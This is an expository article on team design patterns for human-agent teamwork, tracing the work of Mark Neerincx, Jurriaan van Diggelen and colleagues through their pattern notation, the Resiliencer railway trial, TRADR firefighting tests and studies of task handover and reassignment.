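# Mark Neerincx and team design patterns for human-agent teamwork

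## The 2019 proposal and the problem it addresses

A team design pattern is a reusable description, in pictures and text, of how the members of a team divide tasks and authority, communicate and hand work over. Researchers use such patterns to design human-agent teams, in which one or more people work towards a shared goal with one or more agents. An agent here is a software system or robot that does part of the team's work with some independence, such as a drone that plans its own route or a program that reads medical scans. Jurriaan van Diggelen, Mark Neerincx, Marieke Peeters and Jan Maarten Schraagen proposed collecting these patterns in a library in *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*. The article appeared online in December 2018 and in the March 2019 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

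### Neerincx and the problem of the team player

Neerincx is a principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and professor of human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology. According to his TNO staff profile, *Mark Neerincx*, his research starts from the premise that agents can increasingly operate on their own, possibly as members of human teams, but process information and reach decisions in fundamentally different ways from people. This difference brings opportunities, because an agent can work through far more data than a person can. It also brings risks, because people can guess a good deal about what a human colleague has noticed and where that colleague will hesitate, but the same guesses may fail with an agent.

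In a guest lecture, *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of Human-Agent Partnerships*, Neerincx said his Delft group's mission was to understand and engineer human-agent collaboration. He listed psychology, cognitive engineering and agent technology among the group's methods. The lecture is named after his design method, socio-cognitive engineering, which links the demands of the work, human factors and technology to claims that researchers can test.

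In their 2019 article, Van Diggelen and colleagues observed that human-agent teams show emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between members, so a designer cannot predict it by studying each member alone. Even a capable agent may be a poor team player. They therefore asked how to design agents as adequate team players, which contribute to the processes that improve a team's performance, resilience and learning.

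A military scenario in *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* illustrates the gap. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, including Peeters and Schraagen but not Neerincx, wrote this TNO paper in 2018. In the scenario, a swarm of drones watches the surroundings of a small temporary base. In normal conditions the drones select their sensors, coordinate their flight paths and choose what to send to the base commander, who has little to do and only a slight grasp of the situation. When the drones detect something odd or meet a situation they cannot handle, the commander has to regain an overview and decide what to do, often with little time. The commander may be less prepared for this if the drones usually manage well by themselves. The problem lies in the handover from the drones to the commander, so better flying or sharper cameras would not solve it.

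The same TNO paper names three basic requirements for coordination, which its authors took from earlier research:

- Common ground: team members share beliefs about the state of the world, their goals and the conventions of the task.
- Interpredictability: they can predict one another's actions with reasonable accuracy.
- Directability: they can redirect one another's behaviour.

All three are relations between team members, so building them into one agent is not enough. Yet the TNO researchers observed that most common architectures for autonomous systems ignored teaming and concentrated on functions such as planning and sensing.

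Van Diggelen gave a civilian example in a November 2019 talk, *Human and AI* (van Diggelen, 2019). Neural networks had become very good at finding malignant tissue in X-ray images, and he sorted the effects on radiologists into three groups. When software takes over a task completely, such as reading images, radiologists lose the skill. When it supports them in a task, such as planning a patient's treatment, they have to keep their expertise and also learn to use the software. Some tasks are new, such as retraining the software. A hospital that buys an image reader therefore changes its staff's work, even if no one planned the change.

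The problem of making agents team players was already familiar by 2019. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*, noted that early research had aimed almost exclusively at making agents more autonomous, while much of the newer work examined what joint activity requires. Van Diggelen, Neerincx and their co-authors joined that newer line of research. They added a common form in which designers could record, compare and reuse solutions.

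### Patterns, from buildings to teams

Design patterns come from architecture. Van Diggelen's talk referred to the architect Christopher Alexander and *A Pattern Language*, the 1977 book by Alexander and his colleagues. Alexander held that every town and building consists of recurring patterns. In one of his best-known examples, he argued that architects should give each room outdoor space on at least two sides, because people tend to prefer rooms with daylight from two sides to rooms with windows in only one wall. Each of his patterns describes a recurring problem and the forces behind it, a solution and its consequences, and links to other patterns. A reader could start with a few patterns and follow the links to develop a whole design.

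Software engineers took up the idea in the 1990s. In 1995, Erich Gamma and three co-authors published a catalogue that described each pattern by its name, the problem it addresses, its solution, and its good and bad consequences. Later authors added "anti-patterns", recurring arrangements that do harm, and ways to correct them.

*Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2023), which Neerincx co-wrote with Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues, stressed that a design pattern offers a general idea of how to address a recurring problem rather than a rigid template, and that each application depends on the situation. One example in the paper is a ground robot that searches a burning factory. When the robot finds a victim, it determines whether it can handle the case alone. If it can't, it alerts a human first responder and passes on its information. The drones at the military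 base have different tasks and machinery, but they divide the work with people in much the same way. The agent acts alone until it reaches the limit of its abilities, and then a person takes over. A team design pattern is meant to capture this kind of resemblance.

Long before 2019, researchers had described how work is divided between people and machines, most often with scales that rank how much a machine does by itself. A position on such a scale shows how one function is divided, but not who else is in the team or how its members coordinate. Van Tuijn and colleagues credit team design patterns to van Diggelen and his co-authors, and treat the patterns as part of socio-cognitive engineering. They describe the patterns as an expansion of the older models, with diagrams that show how a whole team arranges its roles, responsibilities and coordination.

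### The 2016 forerunner

Neerincx was first author of an earlier attempt, written with van Diggelen and Leo van Breda. *Interaction Design Patterns for Adaptive Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork in High-Risk Domains*, presented at a conference in Toronto in 2016, describes a small set of patterns for disaster response, in which people, software and robots work together and the division of tasks has to change with the circumstances.

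TU Delft's *Team Design Patterns*, a summary of this line of research, lists the four concepts with which the 2016 paper described a pattern:

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Actor | Human, agent or robot |
| Relationship | Supervisory, collaborative or both |
| Location | Same place or distant |
| Status | Proto or grounded |

The drone scenario would fit this scheme easily. Its actors are a human and several robots, the relationship combines elements of supervision and collaboration, and the location is distant.

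Status, unlike the other three concepts, concerns the pattern itself and the evidence for it. A "proto" pattern is still under construction, while a "grounded" one has support, for example from an experiment. The label matters to anyone who wants to reuse a pattern, because the word "pattern" suggests a proven solution and a neatly drawn idea can look as authoritative as a tested one.

The paper gave three example patterns. One covers adjustable work agreements, in which the human sets explicit commitments with the agent about who does which task and when in a particular work context, and can change them later. Another addresses an operator's need to stay near the workstation when an event requiring immediate action may occur. The third covers managing many interactions between humans and agents at once.

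These examples are of different kinds. An agreement about tasks concerns how the team is organised, whereas managing many simultaneous interactions has more to do with how information reaches a person. The Delft group later separated the two, keeping the name "team design pattern" for the first kind and using "interaction design pattern" for reusable descriptions of how information passes between a person and an agent, for example in a notification or a dialogue. The 2016 paper predates this distinction, and TU Delft describes its contents as a mix, despite its title.

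The four concepts also do not cover time. They describe who is involved, how the actors relate to one another and where they are, but not the order of events. The operator's pattern depends on timing, since the need to stay close arises only when an event may be near. By 2019, van Diggelen had named time and nesting (placing one pattern inside another) as the two points on which team design patterns focus.

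### The library and its two uses

Van Diggelen, Neerincx, Peeters and Schraagen proposed using their library at two stages. While developing a system, designers identify the team patterns they want and create agents that can play their part in them. Once the team is at work, the agents use the patterns to help the team develop and to mitigate problems as they arise.

The first use is close to Alexander's, but the second has no counterpart in architecture, where only the people who plan a building consult the patterns. The second also requires far more capable technology. To improve a team in this way, an agent has to recognise which pattern the team is following, assess whether it currently serves the team, and have some means of bringing about a better one. A drawing that a human designer understands at a glance is of little help to an agent, so the 2019 proposal defines its patterns using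 a team ontology, a formal list of concepts and their relations that software can reason with.

Patterns in the library can be constructive or destructive, and they can apply to an individual member or to the whole team. One reason to include destructive patterns is that an agent can hardly mitigate a problem it has no description of. Describing patterns at both levels serves the same purpose. For example, if two operators each assume that the other is watching an alarm, it can go unanswered even if neither is careless. An agent that checked the operators one by one might find nothing wrong, because the destructive pattern exists only at the team level.

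The article illustrated the idea with cases from space and the railways. In one pattern, team members huddle to solve local and global problems. Another is for reflection after action, in which a team uses a display called the Resiliencer to look back on work it has just finished.

The Resiliencer existed before the article did, and signallers on the Dutch railways had used it at work. Siegel and Schraagen (2017), in *Beyond procedures*, described its design and a trial in the rail control centre at Alkmaar, which handles about a thousand train routes a day to the north and west of Amsterdam. Procedures govern a signaller's work, and signallers seldom discussed small departures from them unless something had gone wrong. The Resiliencer was meant to give them material for such a discussion after every shift. Its main screen compared the shift with a reference period, such as the previous week,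 on three measures:

- Punctuality, from the accumulated delay of late trains in the area.
- Workload, from operational data such as the number of trains and phone calls, and from the signallers' own ratings on a scale of one to nine every five minutes. The calculation from operational data built on a model of cognitive task load that Neerincx had published in 2003.
- Safety, from the number of times that trains approached a red signal. Trains that actually passed one were too rare to discuss after each shift: there were 112 cases in the whole country in 2014, less than one a month for each control post.

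From the overview, a signaller could reach the particular train or workstation behind a change in three clicks.

The trial ran from Monday to Friday. Towards the end of the early and late shifts, the signallers and their team leader gathered in front of a large screen and talked through the shift. Siegel and Schraagen had also recorded a session without the display on the Thursday before. In that session the signallers relied on memory, nobody mentioned a specific train number, and the conversation stayed on general logistics. Over the following week they increasingly analysed their work and reasoned about it. A near-accident occurred at the start of the observations, and the kinds of topics raised in the reflections resembled those that had played a part in it. Siegel and Schraagen concluded that a team can find relevant lessons on days when things go right.

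The evidence is encouraging but thin. The trial covered one control centre for less than a week, with a single session for comparison. Because that session came first, the signallers may have reflected better later partly through practice. The study recorded what they talked about but did not test whether they handled the next emergency better. The Resiliencer is also a modest example of teamwork with an agent, since it displayed and searched data while the team leader ran the session and the people did the reflecting. It did not notice when the team was in difficulty and step in.

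Success in one control room also does not show that the same pattern would help a different team, and helping different teams is the main promise of a pattern library. Van Zoelen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet shown that team design patterns drawn from particular systems could be shared and applied in other contexts. They set out to provide that evidence by deriving patterns from four use cases, ranging from firefighting to wildlife monitoring.

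## How a pattern is drawn and written down

Most later work draws its patterns in a notation that Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson presented in *Team Design Patterns* at a 2019 conference in Kyoto. Neerincx was not a co-author, although he and his colleagues have since used the notation. Van Diggelen and Johnson set four requirements for it, which van Diggelen repeated in his talk that November. A pattern should be:

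- Simple enough for a wide range of people, including non-experts, to discuss teamwork with it.
- General enough to represent many kinds of teamwork.
- Descriptive enough to show how solutions and situations differ.
- Structured enough for designers to get from the intuitive picture to a formal specification.

These requirements conflict. A picture with few symbols is easy to read, but it may make two quite different teams look alike. Each symbol added to tell them apart is one more for the reader to learn.

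### The symbols

Students at TU Delft summarised the main definitions in 2022, when they used the notation to design a robot that helps people with dementia through the day.

| Element | Meaning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A human or a machine | Figure of a person or robot |
| Physical work | Handling tangible objects | Filled object in the actor's hands |
| Cognitive work | Thinking or processing information | Filled head |
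| Direct work | Moves the team closer to its goal | Dark red |
| Indirect work | Helps the team work better without moving it closer to the goal | Pale red |
| Off-task work | Has nothing to do with the goal and is not meant to help the team | Dark grey |
| Open communication | Two actors can exchange information | Dotted line between them |
| Supervision | One actor oversees another | Dotted line with an arrow |

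Suppose a drone searches a forest for a missing hiker while an operator watches its battery level. Flying is direct physical work, and scanning the images for the hiker is direct cognitive work. Watching the battery is indirect work because it keeps the drone in the air but does not itself locate the hiker. Answering an email about next month's roster would be off-task work, which belongs in the drawing because it takes up attention that the team may suddenly need. Designers can also give each kind of work a number for how engaged the actor is in it, for example to show that the operator gives the battery only a tenth of their attention.

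All of this fits into a single frame, which shows who does what during one phase of the work. When the division of tasks changes, a solid arrow leads to the next frame. A dotted arrow from an actor to that solid arrow means the actor may start the transition. Without a dotted arrow, the transition happens automatically.

The symbols vary between authors. Van Stijn (2021), in *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, a master's thesis at TNO with Neerincx as a supervisor, drew actors carrying blocks labelled with their tasks. The blocks are opaque for direct work and partly transparent for indirect work, and other symbols mark moral tasks and moral capacity. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, filled an actor's head with dots to show indirect work. Depending on the version, a dotted mark can stand for an open channel,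 a right to start a transition or a kind of work. Fleiner, Zvekan and Hatas (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of the Visual Notation for Team Design Patterns*, reviewed the original notation and its dialects. They judged it powerful but warned that its shortcomings might hinder worldwide adoption.

### The written template

Each pattern also has a written part that explains when to choose it and what its drawbacks are, since a picture does not show these. Van Diggelen gave the example of teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine from a distance.

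| Field | Entry for teleoperation |
|---|---|
| Use when | The machine has limited autonomy and skilled operators are available |
| Positive effect | Control lies clearly at a single point, the human operator |
| Negative effect | The human has a heavy task load |
| Example | Steering an uncrewed aircraft |
| Human's work | Teleoperating, engagement 1.0 |
| Machine's work | Teleoperating, engagement 0.1; carrying out instructions, engagement 1.0 |

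The template classes teleoperating as direct cognitive work and carrying out instructions as direct physical work. The machine's two values add up to 1.1, so they evidently describe its engagement in each task separately rather than shares of one fixed capacity. The operator's value of 1.0 shows the pattern's drawback, since a person fully engaged in steering one aircraft has no attention left for another.

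The template only partly meets the requirement to provide a path to formal specification. Software can compare the actors, types of work and engagement values directly, but the conditions and effects are written in ordinary sentences. Before a formal reasoning program could decide whether to use teleoperation, someone would have to define what counts as a skilled operator and as limited autonomy.

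Later authors changed the template to suit their purposes. *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, March 2021) added numbered steps and separate lists of requirements for the human and the agent. One of its patterns has a diagnostic program supervised by a developer, who must have enough working memory to check the program's accuracy and fairness. The same pattern lists mental overload and underload among its disadvantages.

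### A guide dog in three versions

An example from van Stijn shows how much a small change to a pattern can alter a team. A blind man called Jason is walking to a doctor's appointment with a robotic guide dog. At a T-junction on a country road they need to turn right, but someone cries for help from the left.

The simplest pattern has one frame, in which the dog guides Jason and Jason follows. It does not cover the cry for help, so designers who relied on it might build a team that ignores the cry and carries on to the doctor.

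A fuller pattern gives Jason the extra task of scanning for anything unusual, and the right to start a transition. Scanning is indirect work because it does not bring the pair closer to the appointment. When Jason hears the cry, he can move the team into another frame, where the dog stands still while he decides whether to change the route. The team can now respond, but only to things Jason notices, and he would probably walk past a cyclist lying unconscious and silent in a ditch.

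In the most elaborate pattern, the dog scans too and may also start the transition. It may see things that Jason cannot, or hear better than he does. Once they have stopped, Jason still decides where they go, but the dog helps him decide, for example by estimating how urgently the other person needs help or by reminding him how urgent his own appointment is.

The dog needs the new task of scanning to know when to start a transition, and it needs the new right to start one because otherwise it might detect the cyclist and keep walking. The notation separates the task from the right, so designers have to decide on each. It does not show how sensitive the dog should be. If the dog stopped for every parked tractor, Jason would be late and might learn to ignore it.

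### Why a handover needs its own frame

Jason and the dog stop before they change tasks, but many teams have to pass work between members while it continues. Van Diggelen and colleagues addressed this with a pattern called phased autonomy, in which a person starts a task by hand and then chooses to pass it to an agent.

They applied their patterns to intelligence analysis. In their scenario, someone spots an unknown drone near a military site. An analyst has to find out whether the sighting signals a coming attack or espionage, or is a false alarm, using sources such as social media and camera feeds. Doing this by hand is slow and tedious, and software agents can collect and cross-check far more information than the analyst can.

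Van Diggelen and his co-authors put a handover frame between the frames for manual and autonomous work, because handing over a task takes work. The analyst may have to explain which hypotheses look promising and which sources are off limits before the agents can do anything useful. Without the handover frame, the drawing would suggest that the task changes hands instantly.

The need for a handover phase is even clearer when work returns to a person. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023), which Neerincx co-wrote, gives the example of an autonomous car that unexpectedly passes full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has too little time and awareness of the situation to take over properly. With a separate handover frame, designers have to work out what the car and driver do before the driver takes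 control.

Even in the highly autonomous frame of phased autonomy, the person gives a little attention to monitoring the agent, in preparation for a return to manual work. This indirect work is easy to overlook because it usually produces nothing visible. If a manager thought the analyst was idle and assigned another full-time task, the analyst would be unprepared for a safe handover. The same applies to the base commander in the drone scenario.

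Monitoring the agents does not by itself let an analyst control them. In the fully autonomous mode of the researchers' test software, the analyst could not correct the agents' mistakes or keep them away from sensitive sources. To intervene, an analyst also needs the right to start a transition, as Jason does.

### A survey of twenty researchers

Van Diggelen and Johnson's first requirement was simplicity. Van Stijn tested the notation with researchers and designers at TNO, using patterns for a planned system to support type 2 diabetes care. The system might make less accurate predictions for some ethnic groups, and correcting this could lower its overall accuracy. Two of the patterns showed different ways for a developer and an agent to detect and correct such bias. Two sub-patterns showed a single step, changing the prediction model, in more detail.

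Van Stijn would have preferred a focus group in which designers used the patterns together, but used an online questionnaire because of limited time and the COVID-19 pandemic. Twenty of the thirty people invited responded, taking around 45 minutes each. They watched a video that explained the notation using the guide dog example, then rated statements about each pattern from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

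| Measure | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Whether the solution was easy to understand | Mostly positive |
| Coherency | Whether pictures and text formed a coherent whole | Mostly positive |
| Effectiveness | Whether the pattern would lead to appropriate moral decisions in diabetes care | 3 was the most common score for every pattern |
| Generalisability | Whether the solution could apply to systems outside diabetes care | 5 was the most common score, tied with 4 for one sub-pattern |

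The high generalisability scores are opinions, since nobody applied the patterns to another system. Respondents noted that the patterns contained nothing specific to diabetes, but some said this did not make the solutions any more correct. One noted that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness might differ in other settings, such as those with better data.

The effectiveness scores are harder to interpret. Van Stijn acknowledged that "appropriate moral decision-making" was ambiguous, and many respondents said the answer would depend on how developers implemented the pattern. Several found that the patterns prompted people to discuss and spell out important moral requirements. Van Stijn and colleagues suggested that whether a pattern prompts this discussion might be a better measure of effectiveness early in the design process.

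The results on simplicity are mixed. Most respondents found the patterns easy to understand, and van Stijn found no correlation between their scores and their self-rated expertise in any field. That is a good sign for a notation meant for use across disciplines, although a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of twenty. In the least understandable pattern, the agent monitors itself for bias, hands the problem to the developer and then helps to solve it. This pattern scored significantly lower than both sub-patterns, which van Stijn attributed partly to its more complex interaction and to unclear terms such as "handover".

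In written comments, some respondents said they could not tell from the arrows who was expected to start a transition, and others found the distinction between direct and indirect work inconsistent. The notation also showed time inconsistently. Tasks did not always run clockwise or from left to right, and successive actions sometimes shared a frame and sometimes had one each. It was also unclear whether some tasks were continuous or recurrent. These complaints are serious because the notation is meant to show who does what, when and on whose initiative. Van Stijn recommended explaining the arrow for initiative and the two kinds of work more clearly.

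The survey also tested only part of the simplicity requirement. All the participants worked at the same research institute and had just watched an explanation of the symbols, so it is still unknown whether a nurse or patient could read a pattern without help.

One invited researcher, an expert in law and ethics, had so many objections that van Stijn replaced the questionnaire with a ninety-minute telephone interview. The expert thought the patterns severely neglected the law, which embodies a society's ethical norms in democratic form, and that designers should start with the requirements of the European Union's data protection regulation and only then work out the moral details that remain ambiguous. Another participant more mildly suggested including lawyers and legislators in the overview.

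### How much detail a pattern should carry

Many respondents also said that details of the interface were missing. Several interaction design specialists said they could not judge a pattern without knowing how the agent would present its information to the developer. Van Stijn replied that such detail belongs in linked interaction design patterns, so that the team pattern can stay general and concentrate on responsibilities.

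The students at TU Delft put this idea into practice with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In their reminder pattern, Pepper gets a person's attention and asks whether they have done a task, such as taking medicine. If they have not, it reminds them, waits for confirmation and congratulates them. Separate interaction patterns specify details, such as playing music first to avoid startling the person. The same team pattern can be used for medicine, meals and calendar events, with a longer wait for a meal than for a pill. But nearly every step of the team pattern is part of a conversation, so it is hard to distinguish the two kinds of pattern.

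Van Stijn's reply addresses clutter well but is less convincing on effectiveness. If the result depends on the interface, researchers have to test a team pattern with particular interaction patterns to find out whether it works. Some details also belong to both levels. For example, the warning a driver gets before taking over is part of the car's interface, but it determines whether the driver can do the job at all. Interaction patterns also would not make the arrows clearer or supply the missing legal requirements.

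Van Stijn and colleagues wrote that team design patterns should be general and intuitive, but that designers also want enough detail to apply them to a specific situation. Sub-patterns are one way to meet both needs, because a designer can show a single task in detail without crowding the main picture. Respondents gave the two sub-patterns higher coherency scores than the broader patterns, though van Stijn advised against drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

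Van Zoelen and colleagues also had to choose how specific to make the patterns they drew from their four use cases. One early, more specific pattern included the technology involved, such as computer vision with a stereo camera. They published simpler, more general versions to show that the patterns could apply in different fields. They warned that they might have overlooked practical constraints and oversimplified the patterns because few domain experts took part.

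In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn and colleagues compared patterns for an uncrewed naval vessel. Two delegated work uniformly, one by task and the other by goal, while another used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. Domain experts judged that the mixed pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technological realities. To describe such differences, van Tuijn and colleagues named each level of automation and specified whether the human was in, on or out of the loop, which is more precise but gives readers more terms to learn.

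## How patterns are made and used by agents at work

Neerincx and his colleagues use socio-cognitive engineering to find good patterns and check that they work. The method has three parts. In the foundation, designers study the demands of the work, the relevant human factors and what the technology can do. In the specification, they write use cases, requirements for the system and claims about the effects it should have. In the evaluation, they test the claims and use the results to revise the design.

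Willeke van Vught followed this method, then still called situated cognitive engineering, in a 2017 master's thesis for TRADR, a European project on robots for disaster response. The aim was for software agents to warn a team when a task was likely to fail. The foundation drew on research into teamwork, task models and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what may happen next. The specification covered cases such as a robot that has to map a building with a laser scanner when smoke may stop the scanner from working. A suitable requirement would be that an agent detects the conflict and warns the operator, and the matching claim would be that the warning improves the operator's situation awareness. For the evaluation, firefighters used the software in an exercise. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, by Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa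 and colleagues (2018), reports that the agents predicted such conflicts successfully and that the participants found the warnings useful.

### Organisation, team and interaction patterns

Designers can describe the same work at three levels, using team patterns, interaction patterns and organisation patterns. Organisation patterns concern how a team fits into the larger organisation.

At Amatrice in Italy, for example, TRADR's robot unit worked fairly separately from the other emergency services, while at Mirandola it cooperated closely with them. The organisation chooses between these arrangements. Within the unit, a team pattern covers whether a robot may choose its next task or must wait for the team leader. An interaction pattern covers how the robot reports a leaking barrel, such as with a photo on the leader's screen or a spoken message.

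The levels affect one another. For example, a message that worked well in a small team may become a nuisance if several units send their findings to one leader.

### Giving agents the concepts they need

A firefighter who sees a pattern in which "the robot reports what it finds" knows roughly what to expect. The robot's software needs to know what counts as a find, who should hear about it and which tasks might follow. Elie Saad, Koen Hindriks and Neerincx designed an ontology for TRADR that supplies such concepts, using firefighters' own vocabulary where possible. It has four modules:

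- Actors, with their roles, abilities, workload and battery levels.
- Communication, including devices, messages and photos.
- The environment, such as explosions, fires and barrels.
- The mission, including tasks, their progress and points of interest.

Agents can act on the links between these concepts. Suppose a team leader wants every fire inspected for explosion risk before anyone tries to put it out. The leader adds an inspection task and links it to fires. When the team finds another fire, the agents look up the link and propose both inspecting the fire and extinguishing it. The leader still decides whom to send.

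This is a simple form of learning, because the agents repeat connections that people have made. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues chose it partly for its simplicity, because agents whose behaviour changes over time can be hard to predict, and firefighters may then trust them too much or too little. The researchers acknowledged that they still had to evaluate this choice with firefighters in practice.

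### Work agreements

An ontology gives agents a vocabulary but does not commit them to anything. In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) looked for the smallest set of concepts that could express such commitments flexibly, and settled on six. The last column gives an invented example based on the kinds of agreement TRADR used.

| Concept | Meaning | Illustrative agreement |
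|---|---|---|
| Creditor | The member who receives the commitment | Team leader |
| Debtor | The member who has to carry it out | Ground robot |
| Antecedent | The condition that triggers it | The robot finds something that is not urgent while the leader's workload is high |
| Consequent | The task that follows | Hold the notification until the workload drops |
| Lifespan | How long the agreement applies | Until the end of this sortie |
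| Acceptance | Whether both sides have agreed to it | Leader and robot have both accepted |

An accepted agreement is active only when its antecedent is true. The leader and the robot may accept this one before they set out, but it has no effect while the leader has time to read messages. If the robot photographs an empty barrel while the leader is busy, for example, the agreement becomes active and the robot holds back the notification. If it finds a victim instead, the antecedent is false and the robot reports at once.

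An agreement can involve several creditors or several debtors, but nobody can be both at once in the same agreement. An agreement without a lifespan applies generally. Team members can also change agreements during a mission through a settings window, which lets them adapt a general pattern to their team and situation.

The example depends on knowing how busy the leader is, which TRADR's robots could not measure. During the exercise, a human observer judged the leader's workload and entered it in the database, so the robots could time their messages by it. A real fire service would need another way to supply this information.

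### The tests in Rotterdam

The TRADR researchers tested their system with firefighters in Rotterdam, at the fire brigade school in June 2017 and at a training plant that November. The scenario was an industrial accident that took several sorties to explore. Each team had a leader, two operators with ground robots and a pilot with a drone.

Mioch and colleagues reported that the work agreements produced the adaptive behaviour they wanted from the robot, and that the tests led them to refine the framework. The firefighters agreed that a team needs explicit agreements about communication and tasks, including with its robots. They also said that the right agreement depends on the mission, the task and the people, and team leaders differed in what they wanted. These differences support making agreements adjustable, but showing that teams do better with agreements would require a comparison with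 teams that have none.

The agents were supposed to follow the mission by listening to the team, but speech recognition was disappointing. The developers had little training data, and the firefighters improvised in English, which they did not speak fluently. The software also failed to detect when tasks started and stopped, so people had to update the task list by hand.

The firefighters entered only 23% of the tasks and updates in one sortie and 56% in another. The researchers later estimated that the software would probably have captured 73% and 88% if its triggers had worked. These estimates rely on speech that people annotated after the exercise, so a system that misheard the team would presumably do worse. The firefighters said an automatic list would save them time, but they worried that mistakes in it could cause confusion at a critical moment.

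These gaps matter for one of the more ambitious ideas in this research, that an agent might detect and mitigate a team leader's micro-management. The agent would need a record of what the leader had ordered and how much freedom the operators had been left. In the first of those sorties, more than three-quarters of that record was missing. The agent would also need a baseline for what is normal, because the firefighters in Rotterdam usually received one task at a time, which an agent could easily mistake for micro-management. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues reported no test of such an agent, so it remains a proposal.

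### Asking firefighters which agent they want

The differences between team leaders raise the question of how much an agent should do for each of them. Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, put it to firefighters. They were developing software that predicts how a cloud of hazardous gas will spread, and they wrote three patterns for it:

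- An informing agent keeps the firefighter up to date on the current and predicted situation.
- An advising agent also recommends what to do.
- A deciding agent chooses an action and carries it out.

In an online survey, nineteen firefighters with leading roles worked through two accident scenarios, a train accident with a chlorine spill and an industrial accident with escaping sulphur dioxide. The informing and advising agents gave simulated help. The firefighters then revisited three of their decisions and said whether they would let the deciding agent handle them.

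Their answers depended on the decision. Most (74%) would let the agent warn colleagues inside the danger zone on its own, but the same share preferred that it only give advice on alerting the public. They had no clear preference about the agent's role in deciding where to send measurement teams. Beuker and colleagues suggested that firefighters hand over control more readily when a decision affects citizens less. Another possible reason is that a false warning to a colleague is easier to correct than a false public alarm.

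Expertise seemed to matter too. Hazardous materials officers followed the advising agent's recommendations 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% for commanders and policy makers. When the advice was about alerting the public, 46% of the officers rejected it, compared with 13% of the others. But there were only eleven officers and eight others, so these percentages represent about five people and one person.

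The firefighters rated the informing and advising agents almost equally helpful, at 4.26 and 4.1 out of 5. They also answered 87% of questions about the situation correctly, with no difference between the two agents. The survey therefore gives little reason to choose one pattern for everybody. But it measured preferences at a computer, without the pressure of a real incident. A firefighter who accepts a deciding agent in a survey may feel differently about taking orders from one during an incident.

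Beuker and colleagues planned to add a fourth pattern, based on work agreements, to govern the choice among the other three. A commander could then agree in advance that the agent may warn colleagues on its own but may only give advice on alerting the public.

### Extracting patterns from four use cases

Beuker and colleagues started with patterns and asked firefighters to judge them, whereas van Zoelen and colleagues had participants work from use cases toward patterns. At a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022, four groups of about six people each received a use case and templates based on socio-cognitive engineering. They first described the people involved and their values, then mapped how people and agents would exchange information and learn from each other. They defined what the agents should do, and what good or bad effects might follow, last.

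After the workshop, the researchers and participants held online meetings to turn these designs into general patterns. They looked for patterns that would fit the original use case and at least one of the others, and published three.

| Pattern | Division of work | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| AI Advisor and Human Performer | The agent suggests options, and the person chooses | Phone repair and wildlife monitoring |
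| AI Performer and Human Assistant | The agent works alone and asks for help when needed | Firefighting |
| AI Performer and Human Validator | The agent works alone and reports information, which the person checks | Firefighting, phone repair, wildlife monitoring and emotional support for children |

The validator pattern is the best evidence that people can describe quite different work in the same terms. In wildlife monitoring, an expert checks how the agent interprets sounds and images of animals. In the children's example, a robot talks with a child and records what it learns, and an expert checks and corrects the record. In both cases the agent uses the corrections to improve.

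Van Zoelen and colleagues had not yet evaluated any of the three patterns in a working system, and the fact that the patterns fit several cases doesn't show that they work in them. The researchers made the patterns more general until they fitted the cases, so some overlap was built into the method. They also gave only one example of the assistant pattern, which falls short of their own aim. The validator pattern covers both a wildlife expert who can check a recording next week and a robot that may need to answer an upset child immediately, but it leaves the difference in timing to the designer.

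### Does a pattern improve performance?

Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) came closer to an answer in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*. They are also at TNO, but Neerincx was not a co-author. They studied a pattern called proactive task reassignment, in which team members ask one another to take over tasks that suit them better.

They turned the pattern into rules that software could follow. An idle agent accepts any request. A busy agent declines if the other agent is more skilled at the task, if the task is too far away, or if it is much busier than the other agent. Otherwise, it accepts.

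The first test used teams of five software agents and no people. The agents searched a simulated naval ship for fires, leaks, casualties and broken equipment. Each kind of team completed 100 searches at each of two difficulty levels.

| How the team divided repairs | Average time, easy search | Average time, difficult search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | 2,742 | 3,453 |
| Exchanges based on skill | 1,468 | 1,982 |
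| Exchanges based on skill, distance and workload | 1,596 | 2,289 |

Exchanging tasks cut the average time by about a third to almost a half. The agents that considered more factors were slower than those that looked only at skill, possibly because the researchers had set the limits for distance and workload badly. So the benefit depends on both the pattern and how designers implement it. Unlike people in a new team, all the agents had perfect knowledge of one another's skills.

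The second test therefore examined whether agents could help people acquire this knowledge. Schadd and colleagues recruited 44 people and analysed data from 36. Each person worked with two software agents on the ship search and on a search for victims in damaged buildings. The agents explained why they requested, accepted or declined an exchange in only one of the two tasks.

Participants were better at predicting what the agents would do after working with agents that explained themselves. They scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.59 without explanations, where 1 meant every answer was correct. They also gave more valid reasons for exchanging tasks. However, they were no better at naming the best agent for a task, so the explanations improved only part of their mental model, their internal picture of how the task and the team work.

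The explanations did not improve participants' ratings of team performance either, and the researchers reported no other measure of it. Participants found the collaboration equally fluent with and without explanations. A team could become faster without its members finding the work more fluent, and these ratings would not show that improvement. The effect on mental effort is unclear, because the article's text reports no significant effect of explanations while its table of statistics shows one.

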